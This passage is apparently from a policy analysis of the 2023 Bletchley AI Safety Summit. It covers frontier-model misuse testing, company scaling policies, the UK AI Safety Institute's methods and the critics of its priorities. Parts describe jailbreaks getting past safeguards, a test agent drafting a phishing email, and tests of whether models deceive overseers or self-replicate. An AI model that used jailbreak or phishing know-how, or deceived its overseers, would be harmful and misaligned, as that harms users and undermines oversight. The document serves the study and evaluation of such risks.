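Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the fourth roundtable, on the spread of frontier AI through society. Her group concluded that known systems posed societal risks that were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The third roundtable, on loss of control and chaired by Singapore's Josephine Teo, made a weaker claim about existing AI. It concluded that current models did not present an existential risk and that future ones might or might not. The summary of Schaake's discussion does not explain how existing models would bring down a democracy, so it is hard to know what evidence would test the claim.

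Schaake's group mostly wanted governments to use their existing tools better, for example by clarifying how privacy and liability rules applied to AI. This partly supports the British argument that other bodies could deal with societal harms. But the group also asked for technical evaluations of models to include "societal metrics". A state testing team with enough staff could measure these without dropping its work on weapons or hacking.

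In the chair's summary the next day, the UK government acknowledged that participants had "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised". It wrote that they had recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as "particularly pressing", but also that they wanted current harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as frontier risks, which leaves it unclear what made the frontier risks particularly pressing.

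The summary answers that work on one group of risks does not exclude work on the other. This is true of governments as a whole, which have many departments, but less true of a two-day meeting or a new testing team deciding which test to build first.

Cuéllar gives a similar account from inside the discussions, though his institute had advised the UK on the summit and he praised its success. Some delegates, he wrote, urged the others not to lose sight of bias, disinformation and lost jobs while they pursued catastrophic risks that might seem more abstract. Others wanted people in poorer as well as richer countries to benefit from AI. Few denied that these things mattered, and the arguments were about how to deal with them. Like the UK, he did not say who took which side. In both accounts, the delegates who wanted a wider agenda asked for additions, and neither mentions anyone asking to remove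 biological or cyber misuse.

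## How safety testing was tied to the named harms

The governments at Bletchley agreed that cybersecurity and biotechnology were fields of special concern, but they never agreed to test models specifically for cyber or biological misuse. The Declaration refers only to measuring "potentially harmful capabilities", and the testing statement of 2 November mentions neither field. Officials and companies linked testing to these harms by arguing that nobody can reliably predict which harmful abilities a new model will have, so somebody has to measure them. They argued that the job falls first to the companies that build the models, but that governments have to run the tests that require secret knowledge.

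### Abilities that developers cannot predict

The argument starts in the Declaration, which the UK government published, with the remark that frontier capabilities are hard to predict.

Amodei (2023) told delegates in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold each year, and that models improved fairly steadily as a result. But he said it was very difficult to predict when a model would gain a particular skill, such as the ability to construct a biological weapon. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might suddenly be able to fire a rocket booster.

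A developer trains a language model to predict text and does not choose its skills one by one. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes "emergent capabilities", which larger models have and smaller ones lack. Developers often do not intend or foresee these capabilities, and sometimes discover them long after release.

*Emerging processes*, the UK government's 27 October guide to company practice, advised companies to test at several points. Before training a large model, they could test similar or earlier ones to see how an ability grows with size. They could test again during training, before release and at regular intervals afterwards, since an update can make old results worthless. The advice about earlier models assumes that abilities are partly predictable. If they weren't, a dangerous skill could appear between any two tests.

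Models' unpredictability is a good reason to test them, but testers also need to know what to look for. The guide gives attacking computers, deceiving or manipulating people, and helping with biological, chemical or radiological weapons as examples of dangerous capabilities. Its example of help with weapons is troubleshooting, the kind of assistance that Sandbrink had thought might replace some tacit knowledge. Officials also wanted companies to test for bias, weak security and models acting in ways that neither users nor developers wanted.

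### What the companies promised

The Bletchley Declaration says that frontier developers should meet their "particularly strong responsibility" for safety partly through testing. It does not call for outside testers or specify any test.

Many leading companies had already committed in July to six of the guide's nine areas. The UK added three: preventing and monitoring misuse, controlling training data, and "responsible capability scaling". Under the last of these, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too risky and which protections it would then need, and prepares to pause development or release if those protections are not in place. Officials wanted these thresholds to be specific enough that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

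The UK government had asked the companies to describe their policies in the same nine areas, and it published links to their answers on the day the guide came out. Only Anthropic had a finished scaling policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* sorts models into "AI Safety Levels", loosely based on American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed Claude at level 2, for models that might give instructions for a bioweapon, but whose instructions are either too unreliable to be useful or available through a search engine. A model reaches level 3 if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it begins to act autonomously. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if it could not meet the safety requirements for a model's level.

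The misuse half of the level 3 definition is close to a test of uplift, and exceeding its threshold would have consequences. But observers could easily disagree about what "substantially" means. Anthropic's summary uses bioweapons as its example of misuse and does not mention hacking.

OpenAI (2023) was still writing its policy, which would track cybersecurity, persuasion, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. It also reported that, before GPT-4's release, testers had put questions about acquiring weapons to both the model and ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough for someone to obtain a weapon.

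OpenAI's comparison with web search addressed a question that the UK's discussion paper had treated as open that same week. The comparison did not settle the question, because OpenAI did not report the number of testers or questions, and faster research may make little difference to someone who then fails in the laboratory.

OpenAI had also hired cybersecurity experts to test GPT-4. They found that it could explain some flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at writing attacks that exploited them. In response, OpenAI trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests.

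Google DeepMind was developing tests for biosecurity, cybersecurity, persuasion and self-replication. Its tests of language models already in use mostly covered harmful content and fairness. It thought current models probably did not need its planned risk controls, but it wanted the controls ready for later models.

Within days, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best*, compared six companies' policies with the guide. They divided the guide into 42 practices and gave a policy two points for each practice it met, one for each it might meet, and none for each it failed to meet. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Meta lost points mainly on securing its models and preventing misuse, which the reviewers linked to its support for open release. None of the six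 met the practice of preparing for worst-case misuse, for example by being able to withdraw a model quickly.

The scores measure what companies wrote, so a company could earn points for a promise it later broke. They also weight every practice equally, so a watermark for AI-generated pictures counts as much as a plan for a biological emergency.

MIRI, an American research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, was harsher in its *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It judged none of the policies close to adequate and complained that the government had not asked for independent risk assessments. The guide did recommend outside testers, but a risk assessment covers more than a test of what a model can do. It must also consider who might use the model and how likely they are to succeed.

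Later company policies continued to cover biology and hacking. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the testing group METR (formerly ARC Evals), counts twelve companies with published policies. Anthropic has since remarked that every frontier developer's safety framework refers to biological risk, which it found striking because language models are not specialised in biology. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has only three categories, of which one covers biological and chemical capabilities and another covers cybersecurity.

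### Why governments wanted to run some tests themselves

The Declaration only weakly supports testing by governments. It lists "developing relevant public sector capability" among their aims but does not say that they should test models. In its guide, the UK government thought independent experts could carry out most outside tests, but that tests touching on national security might need a secure environment and officials with security clearance.

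A week later, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper for AISI, made the argument more firmly. It states that "only governments" can run tests related to national security, because these tests require very sensitive knowledge.

This argument is partly right. A tester has to know the correct answer to judge a model's answer, and in weapons science the correct answer may be secret. A company might not recognise that its model had worked out something governments had kept hidden for decades. The argument is weaker for hacking, because private security firms know a great deal about breaking into computers. The Frontier AI Taskforce had hired one of them, Trail of Bits, to study the subject.

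The claim that only governments can do this testing is also too strong for biology. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, leading biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing the company's model over a secure connection that lacked the public version's monitoring. Anthropic agreed that the findings were likely to be sensitive, but chose to work with trusted partners, who need not be governments.

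Another reason for British officials was that outsiders could not check the results of tests that companies ran on themselves. This applies to bias as much as to hacking and biology, and a university or charity with enough access could also do the checking. In *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, the UK government press release that closed the summit, Sunak argued that until then only the developers had tested new models. He overstated this, since by OpenAI's account the Alignment Research Center, a separate organisation, had tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves. But OpenAI had decided to give it access, so Sunak's worry about independence still applied.

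### The testing statement

The ten countries that backed the testing statement were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the EU also took part. The ten companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, counted nine companies, perhaps because Google owns Google DeepMind.

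The text published by the UK government states the importance of working together to test the next generation of models against "critical national security, safety and societal risks". Cyber and biological misuse fit easily under national security, but so would many other risks. The word "societal" also covers bias and other harms that Britain had left to other international bodies in September. Governments that disagreed about which risks to prioritise could all accept this scope.

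Participants at the Bletchley summit acknowledged the need to assess new models rigorously both before and after release. Testing before release can reveal a problem while the company can still fix it or hold the model back. Testing after release is necessary because users find abilities that testers missed and companies connect models to new tools.

The UK did not explain why China, India, Brazil and Kenya were not parties to the statement. The text refers to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which may be a reason for China's absence. Each government was to ensure outside testing of models developed in its own country. Neither China nor any Chinese company was in the group, so the plan did not cover models developed in China.

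India, Brazil and Kenya were in a different position because many of their people would use models from the companies in the group. The participants planned to share test results with countries where a model would be used, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". They also hoped to help developing countries build their own testing capacity. Kenya might therefore see some results, but it had no part in deciding what the tests should measure.

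Everything in the statement was voluntary. Governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and "will plan to collaborate" with each other. No company promised to hand over a particular model.

The participants also set no threshold of biological uplift or hacking skill above which a model would be too dangerous to release. Google DeepMind had pointed out that such a decision depends on values as well as measurement, and that somebody has to make it "in a legitimate way". For example, a test might show that a model helps 10 more beginners in every 100 to find the flaw in the online shop, but it cannot show whether the model's help to the shop's programmer makes that acceptable.

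The statement was just as vague about access. The UK's guide suggests giving outside testers enough time, letting them train the model further, and letting them examine the filters and other software around it, but the statement includes none of this. A company could give testers access to a model a few days before release and reasonably claim to have cooperated. There was also no agreement on what would happen after a bad result, so a company could release the model anyway.

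British officials described the outcome in firmer terms than the statement did. Hogarth wrote that the companies had agreed governments should test their models before release. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* reports that seven companies had committed to testing at the British institute. In the statement, the companies welcomed the institute and recognised the value of collaboration, which commits them to much less.

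Some governments wanted more. In the UK's press release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called voluntary commitments good but said they would "not be meaningful without more accountability". Ursula von der Leyen wanted agreed testing standards, inquiries into all serious AI incidents, and a way for trusted outsiders to send alerts. The statement mentions future standards but not incidents or alerts.

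Access still depended on the companies almost three years later. In September 2026, Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it had worked with the institute on earlier models.

### The two institutes and the first list of priorities

The British institute took over from the Frontier AI Taskforce. The UK government gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would test models, do research on safety and share information. It would not be a regulator. The founding paper lists four likely priorities for its first tests:

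- "dual-use capabilities", meaning those most useful to malicious people, such as help with cyber-crime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns or acquiring weapons
- societal impacts, such as bias, loss of privacy and damage to trust in institutions
- system safety and security, including how well safeguards work
- loss of control, including whether a model can deceive the people overseeing it or copy itself

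The founding paper's list of dual-use capabilities is wider than the Declaration's two fields. The October discussion paper had used "Dual Use Science" to mean biology and chemistry, and had put hacking and disinformation under separate headings. The founding paper grouped them all together, presumably because the same test applied to each, which was how much the model helps someone who wants to do harm.

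By February 2024, the UK AI Safety Institute had narrowed its work on misuse. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) limits that work to chemical and biological capabilities and offensive cyber capabilities. The institute explained that these two areas posed a risk of large-scale harm. It had also chosen its overall programme partly by where it had the staff or partners to do the work. Persuasion had moved to the work on autonomous systems, and disinformation was no longer on the misuse list. The new list was closer to the Declaration's two fields than the founding paper's had been.

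The United States set up its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for technical standards. According to CSIS, Kamala Harris announced the institute in her London speech. Its main task was to turn the agency's existing guidance on AI risk into practical steps for testing models and reducing risks, which federal regulators could use in their own rules. The British institute was more of a research body, with priority access to powerful computers. Singapore agreed to work with the British on testing tools.

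### How the institute planned to test

The institute described four methods, ranging from quick and broad to slow and realistic. The first is the automated test, a benchmark that researchers can run on many models to follow a trend. For example, the institute used 101 microbiology questions to compare models from 2021 to 2023, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60%. But the institute called such tests "broad but shallow", and a model that answers questions correctly may not be able to help someone do laboratory work.

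Experts then red team the model, following up on anything worrying in the automated results. They can notice dangerous answers that the question set wasn't designed to test for. The findings depend heavily on who the experts are and how long they have, so two teams may reach different conclusions about the same model.

An uplift study measures how much a model adds to existing tools such as web search, which is what officials most wanted to know. It takes time and many volunteers. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to substitute a safe task and argue that it is similar enough.

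The institute's early work on hacking fell short of that standard. Trail of Bits split a cyber-attack into tasks, such as finding a flaw and copying data out of a system, and scored language models against experts on each one. The institute acknowledged that this method relied on experts' judgement and included no comparison with people working without a model. The method could suggest where a beginner might benefit, but it could not measure uplift.

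The fourth method is to test AI agents. For the summit, the institute and METR demonstrated an agent that researchers had told to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but did not finish setting up an account to send it from. This kind of test provides evidence about both misuse and loss of control because it shows how much of an attack a model can carry out without human help.

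The institute could not test every model, so it chose models based on how accessible they would be and how likely they were to have harmful abilities, which it estimated using measures such as the computing power used in training. It kept its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the results. This is reasonable, because a developer who knew the microbiology questions could train a model to fail them. The secrecy also means outsiders cannot check the institute's work any better than they could check the companies'.

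### Why misuse testing came to include jailbreaks

A capability test and a safeguard test can give opposite impressions of the same model. Suppose testers build 100 small online shops, each with one flaw like the missing check on customers' receipts. They first remove all safeguards from two models, give them the code, and count how many flaws each finds. Then they restore the safeguards and pose as a snoop who admits wanting to read strangers' receipts. Finally, they repeat the snoop's requests with a jailbreak.

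| Out of 100 shops | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the flaw with safeguards removed | 80 | 10 |
| Answers the snoop's open request | 0 | 80 |
| Answers the snoop after a jailbreak | 70 | 100 |
| Gives the snoop working help on an open request | 0 | 8 |
| Gives the snoop working help after a jailbreak | 56 | 10 |

The last two rows assume that each model finds flaws as well when it answers the snoop as it did without safeguards. For instance, Model A answers 70 jailbroken requests and finds the flaw in 80% of them, or 56.

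If the testers looked only at refusals of open requests, they would consider Model A safer, even though it helps the snoop more than five times as often as Model B after a jailbreak. The capability test alone would also mislead them, because it would count against Model A however good its safeguards were. If the company improved those safeguards until a jailbreak worked only once in 100 attempts, Model A would give the snoop less help than Model B and would still be much more useful to an honest programmer.

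The right test also depends on how the company releases the model. People who can download it can remove its safeguards, so the first row matters most. If people can use it only through the company's service, the safeguards matter too.

Jailbreaks became part of misuse testing because safeguards matter more as models become able to do more harm. Once a model can do a lot of harm, its safeguards may be all that prevents a malicious user from getting help. Amodei told delegates that Anthropic would release a level 3 model only if it never gave out the dangerous information, even when world experts tried to extract it. He admitted that this would take research breakthroughs.

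The UK's guide recommended filters on what users ask and what models answer. It advised companies to use examples of jailbreaks when developing the filters, so that the filters would recognise similar attempts. In the founding paper for its AI Safety Institute, the UK government said that existing safeguards could not stop a determined person. Faculty AI, a British company working for the institute, had already found that basic prompting got past a model's safeguards immediately. By February 2024, the institute had made safeguards a separate area of testing, alongside misuse. Since being renamed the AI Security Institute, it has added that developers can use the details of a successful attack to strengthen a model's defences.

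Neither kind of test can prove that a model is harmless. If testers fail to find a jailbreak, a more skilled or patient attacker might still succeed, and a model that does badly in a capability test may do better when prompted differently. The institute said from the start that it would not designate any system as "safe". It gave companies feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy and left them to decide whether to release a model.

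## Critics outside government and the replies to them

While governments and companies worked out how to test models for misuse, people outside government disputed whether misuse deserved so much attention. Trade unions and charities thought the summit had chosen the wrong harms. Supporters of open models thought a few large companies were benefiting from fear, and some safety researchers thought the governments had promised far too little. These critics often disagreed with each other as much as with the British government.

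### Whether the scope was too narrow

On 30 October 2023, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit a "missed opportunity". Connected by Data, a campaign group, organised the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, and announced it in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO also signed. The signatories complained that the people most affected by AI had little say at Bletchley, and that the agenda was mostly speculation about remote existential risks. They gave examples of harm already happening, such as workers sacked by an algorithm and borrowers unfairly profiled because of their postcode.

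In the long extracts that the organisers published, the signatories object to talk of existential risk, which is slightly different from the Declaration's emphasis, and never mention biological or cyber-attacks. Their complaint about remote dangers hardly applies to cyber misuse, because criminals were already using AI for phishing, which harms workers and small businesses too. It applies better to biological misuse, since British officials had cited no case of anyone using a chatbot in an attempted biological attack.

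The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a more detailed case in September, before the UK published its guidance on the summit's scope. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, sorted the harms of AI into four groups: accidents, misuse, harms from how companies build AI (such as poor working conditions) and changes to society as a whole (such as concentrated economic power). They wanted the summit to treat all four as safety issues, as they thought people did with medicines, air travel and food. The comparison is a little stretched, because one of their examples was the affordability of food, which food safety inspectors don't control. But the UK government acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition, so it too had chosen what the term would cover when it used a narrower meaning.

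Davies and Birtwistle also argued that a system's danger depends on where people use it as well as on how capable it is. A program that sifts job applications may be far behind the frontier and still discriminate against thousands of people. Some misuse doesn't require a frontier model either. If an old model can find the missing check in the online shop's code, a snoop can use it to read the same receipts as with the newest model. Davies and Birtwistle went too far in suggesting that a focus on extreme risks would exclude every existing system, but most ordinary systems were outside the summit's scope, however it is interpreted.

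After the September guidance came out, Birtwistle told Tech Monitor that he welcomed the government's international work but was concerned that it had narrowed the summit to frontier AI. In Infosecurity Magazine, Jack Stilgoe of University College London suggested other priorities, including election misinformation, deepfake abuse, labour rights and privacy. The University of Southampton paper *After the Summit* (2023) says that by the end of the summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute was reporting that many people in industry, universities and civil society had rejected the focus as "overly narrow".

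The official reply was that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with these harms. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, answered that the white paper behind Britain's own process "makes no regulatory changes". Evidence in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, later supported her. The committee reported that regulators who testified in November 2023 did not seem to know what had happened to the central support teams they had been promised in March. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, the obvious body to deal with biased systems, had no AI governance specialists and too little money to pursue legal remedies.

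Donelan, the technology secretary, also argued on a Politico podcast that nobody had done in-depth work "solely on the Frontier". AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, published a commentary in reply, arguing that many well-funded organisations worked on frontier and catastrophic risks, often with links to technology companies. Both claims can be true, because Donelan was talking about global discussions and the commentary was about research groups. A government could reasonably want work on frontier risks that did not depend on the industry.

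Defenders also argued that work on frontier risks does not prevent work on current ones. Davies and Birtwistle agreed that safety need not be "a zero-sum game", because testing before release and clearer accountability would help with many kinds of harm. But they took this as a reason to widen the summit. If the two efforts do not compete, the summit could have added bias to its agenda with little loss or left it out with little harm. The disagreement therefore depends on whether ministers' time and attention were scarce.

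Places at the summit were limited. In a statement made there, CDT's *Civil Society Communique* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and others pointed out that they were a small subset of the groups working on AI and could not represent everyone it affected. They also warned that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts on risk would give it still more power. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, told the Lords committee that ministers had pivoted to "the tunnel of safety and security risks". Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, thought the government's work had stayed balanced and only the public rhetoric had changed.

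The Declaration's final wording satisfied some who wanted current harms included. Rashik Parmar, chief executive of BCS, the professional body for computing, told ITPro he was pleased that it covered disinformation, which he considered more pressing than speculation about existential risk. Others saw no need to choose between current harms and future risks. One academic quoted by the University of Oxford listed disinformation, biased public services, advanced cyber-attacks and easier access to biochemical weapons as separate problems that needed different solutions.

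### Doubts about the evidence on biology

The civil society groups mostly argued about which harms should come first. The more specific objections to the biological evidence came from people who took the danger seriously, such as Sandbrink and the British officials who had pointed out that the evidence lacked a comparison with web search.

People who used the evidence did not always repeat these doubts. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee cited the MIT exercise, it wrote that language models could already identify dangerous pathogens, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers. It did not mention the missing comparison, so readers of its report would have thought the finding firmer than the researchers did.

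The committee also raised the other main objection, that information alone is not enough. An attacker would still need some expertise, the right materials and probably sophisticated facilities. Sandbrink and the British security assessment had made similar points.

This objection is good evidence that the danger was limited in 2023, but it is weaker as a prediction. Physical barriers are partly a matter of knowledge, because someone has to know what to buy, where to get it and what to do when an experiment fails. A model that reliably helped with those problems would lower those barriers. Uplift studies can measure that help, though the controlled results came later.

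Experts had similar doubts about hacking. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told the Lords committee that language models made attacks more efficient and easier to start, but had not dramatically increased what attackers could do. The committee replied that even moderate gains could be costly for badly prepared targets. It pointed to WannaCry, a 2017 cyber-attack that affected 30% of NHS trusts and cost £92 million. WannaCry did not involve chatbots, so it shows how vulnerable hospitals were but not how much AI would add to the threat.

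### Whether fear of misuse favoured closed companies

On 31 October, the day before the summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which has since gathered more than 1,800 signatures. The signatories accepted that malicious people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of closed ones. They argued that public access and scrutiny usually make technology safer, and that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They disagreed on how developers should release open models.

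The signatories included people on different sides of several of the summit's disagreements. Marietje Schaake signed and then chaired the roundtable on societal risks. Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral AI also signed, and the company backed the testing statement two days later. Another signatory was Jean-Noël Barrot, France's digital minister. His signature is direct evidence that a member of the French government favoured openness, although it does not show what France asked for in the negotiations.

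The argument about scrutiny is convincing for faults that hurt a model's users. If outsiders find that an open model leaks personal data, its developer can publish a repaired version, and most users will want it. But if outsiders find that the model gives useful help with a weapon, a malicious user has every reason to keep the old copy, so openness helps people discover dangerous capabilities but not remove them.

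Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time and one of Mozilla's signatories, made a more personal attack. In a post of 29 October that DailyAI reproduced, he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to suit their own companies. He told fellow scientists that their warnings were helping people who wanted to ban open AI research. He argued that if regulation destroyed open-source AI, a few companies on America's west coast and in China would control people's "entire digital diet".

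In 2023, LeCun criticised fear of AI in general. The Star's *AI’s future could be ‘open-source’ or closed* (2023) reported that he complained about "doomsday scenarios", which need not involve misuse. He later made the same charge about fear of hacking. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that he responded to Anthropic's account of an AI-driven cyber-attack by accusing such companies of using questionable studies to win rules that would harm open models. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, took much the same message from a speech LeCun gave at the United Nations' open-source week that year.

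LeCun made claims about both motives and danger, but the claim about motives cannot settle whether the danger is real. Amodei might have wanted rules that suited Anthropic and still have been right about biology. Meta also had a conflict of interest, since it released its models openly and limits on open release would have hurt it. Google DeepMind's chief executive called Meta's criticisms preposterous, according to the headline of a Bloomberg article that the Lords committee cites.

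The committee called the risk of capture "real and growing". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, told it that speculative claims about AI risk could help large companies form a government-protected cartel. The committee also looked into Hogarth's earlier investments in AI companies. It saw no suggestion of a link between those investments, his appointment and later changes in policy, but it wanted ministers to publish more about how officials manage such conflicts. It also recommended that the science and technology department have outsiders systematically challenge its policies.

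Participants in the summit's second roundtable gave the main reply to supporters of openness, that nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous capabilities. The UK government's summary of the discussion also lists transparency and easier research as benefits of open models, and calls for an open discussion to balance the risks and benefits. The scientists at the eighth roundtable wanted that discussion held "not too heatedly" and thought it should take a model's size into account.

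An open model cannot be withdrawn once it is released, but this matters only if the model is dangerous. In 2023 open models lagged behind the best closed ones on broad tests. Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, made a similar distinction when he told the Lords that he would be "very much in favour" of open models if they could be frozen in their current state, but that he was worried about the next generation.

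Closed models could also be leaked. The committee described how Meta's LLaMA model leaked onto the online forum 4chan, where users reportedly turned it into hate-speech chatbots within two weeks and evaded take-down notices. It thought hackers, spies or disgruntled employees could release other companies' models in the same way. The committee concluded that banning open models would be disproportionate and probably wouldn't work. It asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways of tracking models after release, and to review how far it was safe to publish the code, training data and weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

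### Whether the governments promised too little

Some critics had the opposite complaint. Mowshowitz thought the Declaration had softened its language on loss of control, and MIRI thought none of the companies' safety policies was close to adequate. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, which represents open technology businesses, told ITPro that the agreement needed hard practicalities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, who had helped score the companies' policies, thought the test would be whether governments cooperated on concrete steps. He wanted them to agree on international standards and monitoring at the next summit.

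Davies and Birtwistle wanted much more attention to current harms. They also wanted governments to turn voluntary commitments into legal requirements with strong penalties. Joseph Thacker, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, was less hopeful about enforcement. He told ITPro that open-source developers "in their basement" would not be fully transparent with governments.

Some discussions at the summit went further than the Declaration. The third roundtable, on loss of control, concluded that it might be suitable to restrict or even pause some aspects of frontier development. The fifth, which Donelan chaired, described company policies as "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation. Sunak, however, had said the government would not rush to regulate. The UK government answered in the chair's summary that participants had raised more ambitious policies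 and agreed to return to them at the next summits, in South Korea and France.

That reply postponed the argument. Beginning with a statement that 28 governments can accept is reasonable, but the critics were right that nobody could enforce it. Their complaint about loss of control is harder to judge, because stronger wording would have needed stronger evidence than the third roundtable had found.

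### The House of Lords inquiry

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published the fullest outside review of the government's priorities on 2 February 2024, after questioning 41 expert witnesses and reading over 900 pages of written evidence on large language models. The committee focused on the following three years and graded how much harm each risk could do using the National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country.

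| Group of risks | What it includes | Scale of harm | The committee's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term security | Familiar cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images, disinformation | Minor to moderate: at most 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds | The most immediate risks |
| Catastrophic | Biological or chemical release, destructive cyber tools, failure of critical infrastructure | Over 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds | Not likely within three years, but possible |
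| Existential | Loss of control over extremely capable systems | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not within three years; highly likely not within ten |

This ranking separates the Declaration's two fields. It puts ordinary hacking in the first group and biological attack in the second, along with much more destructive hacking tools that did not yet exist. The committee expected language models to make existing crimes easier and cheaper before they created new kinds of danger. The government's own security assessment also put cyber-attacks among the most immediate threats.

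The committee wanted faster action on the first group, especially on disinformation before the coming general election. Lyric Jain, who ran a company that counters disinformation, told members that Russia's campaign during the 2016 American election had cost at least $10 million and that comparable materials would now cost $1,000. He also reported that safeguards stopped only 15% of requests for disinformation. Jain had a commercial interest in the subject, but both figures are specific enough for others to check.

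The judgement on catastrophic risks is much less precise. On the government's probability yardstick, "likely" begins at 55%, so "not likely" could mean any probability from almost zero to roughly one in two. McLean told the committee that nobody had specified warning indicators for catastrophic AI risks as scientists had for pandemics. Members called this an "intelligence blind spot". It also weakens their own forecast, because they could not say what signs would have changed their minds.

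The committee thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes safety, and it called fears of human extinction exaggerated. It agreed with the open letter about the imbalance but wanted a different remedy, with much more support for British AI businesses and universities. Hogarth defended the government's priorities, telling members that the national security challenge had "a certain urgency" and that the opportunities could come afterwards.

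Members still wanted ministers to act on severe misuse. They asked the AI Safety Institute to publish how a catastrophe might happen and the warning signs to look for. They also wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, with powers to suspend a release or order a recall, because they thought it "naïve" to rely on voluntary agreements in the long term.

Replying for the government in April, Donelan (2024) welcomed the committee's support for the overall approach but did not adopt its ranking. She wrote that a new government register of AI risks would cover both immediate and catastrophic ones. The AI Safety Institute would begin with misuse in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with loss of control and societal harms. Donelan thus addressed the complaint about balance by including all of these risks, but did not say which would take priority if money or staff ran short.

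Donelan accepted that binding measures would eventually be necessary for developers of the most capable models, but only after the government understood the risks better. She did not agree to introduce mandatory tests at that point, and the response on risk contains no promise to publish warning indicators. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, answered on 2 May and publicly pressed ministers on copyright and market competition, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*. In a further letter on 16 May, Donelan (2024) added that the institute would consider open-source systems.

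### What evidence could settle

Several of these objections depend on facts that can be checked. Experiments can show whether a model helps beginners more than a search engine does, and whether beginners who use one still fail in the laboratory. Testers can measure how close open models are to the best closed ones. Observers can check whether companies keep voluntary promises and whether regulators have enough staff to deal with bias. The Lords had already collected some of the answers about regulators' staffing.

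People could agree on every fact about AI harms and still disagree about which should come first. Suppose one harm has a one in ten chance each year of killing 100 people, and another has a one in 1,000 chance of killing 10,000. Each would kill ten people a year on average. Research could correct any of these numbers, but a minister would still have to choose which harm to prevent first. One minister might choose the rarer disaster because a country would struggle to recover from it, while another might choose the more common one because its victims are easier to identify and protect.

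LeCun and the companies that keep their models closed disagree partly about how much harm people do with open models, which is a question of fact. They also disagree about how much of that risk is worth accepting to stop a few companies from controlling the technology, which is a value judgment.

The Lords committee chose a scale of harm that measures deaths, casualties and economic damage, so a sacking by a faulty algorithm or an unfairly refused loan hardly counts, however many people are affected. The committee discussed bias and discrimination separately and never placed them on the same scale as a biological attack.

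## What later tests and incidents showed about the 2023 claims

In October 2023, British officials admitted that studies of AI and biology had not yet compared chatbots with a search engine, and they cited no controlled study of hacking. Researchers have since made the comparison for biology, and AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. Most of the UK papers' claims about AI's abilities can now be checked. The claims about harm are harder to check, because tests of a model's abilities don't show what attackers have done with it.

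The table sets the main forecasts in the discussion paper and Annex B beside what had happened by December 2026.

| Claim in the 2023 papers | Stated probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI fully automates hacking by 2025 | "Unlikely" (25–35%) | Did not happen by then, but in 2026 models completed whole simulated attacks without human help |
| Open-source models overtake the leading commercial ones by 2025 | "Highly unlikely" (10–20%) | Did not happen, though they were only months behind |
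| AI makes attacks easier for less sophisticated people | "Almost certainly" (95–100%) | Well supported for work at a computer, unproven for work in a laboratory |
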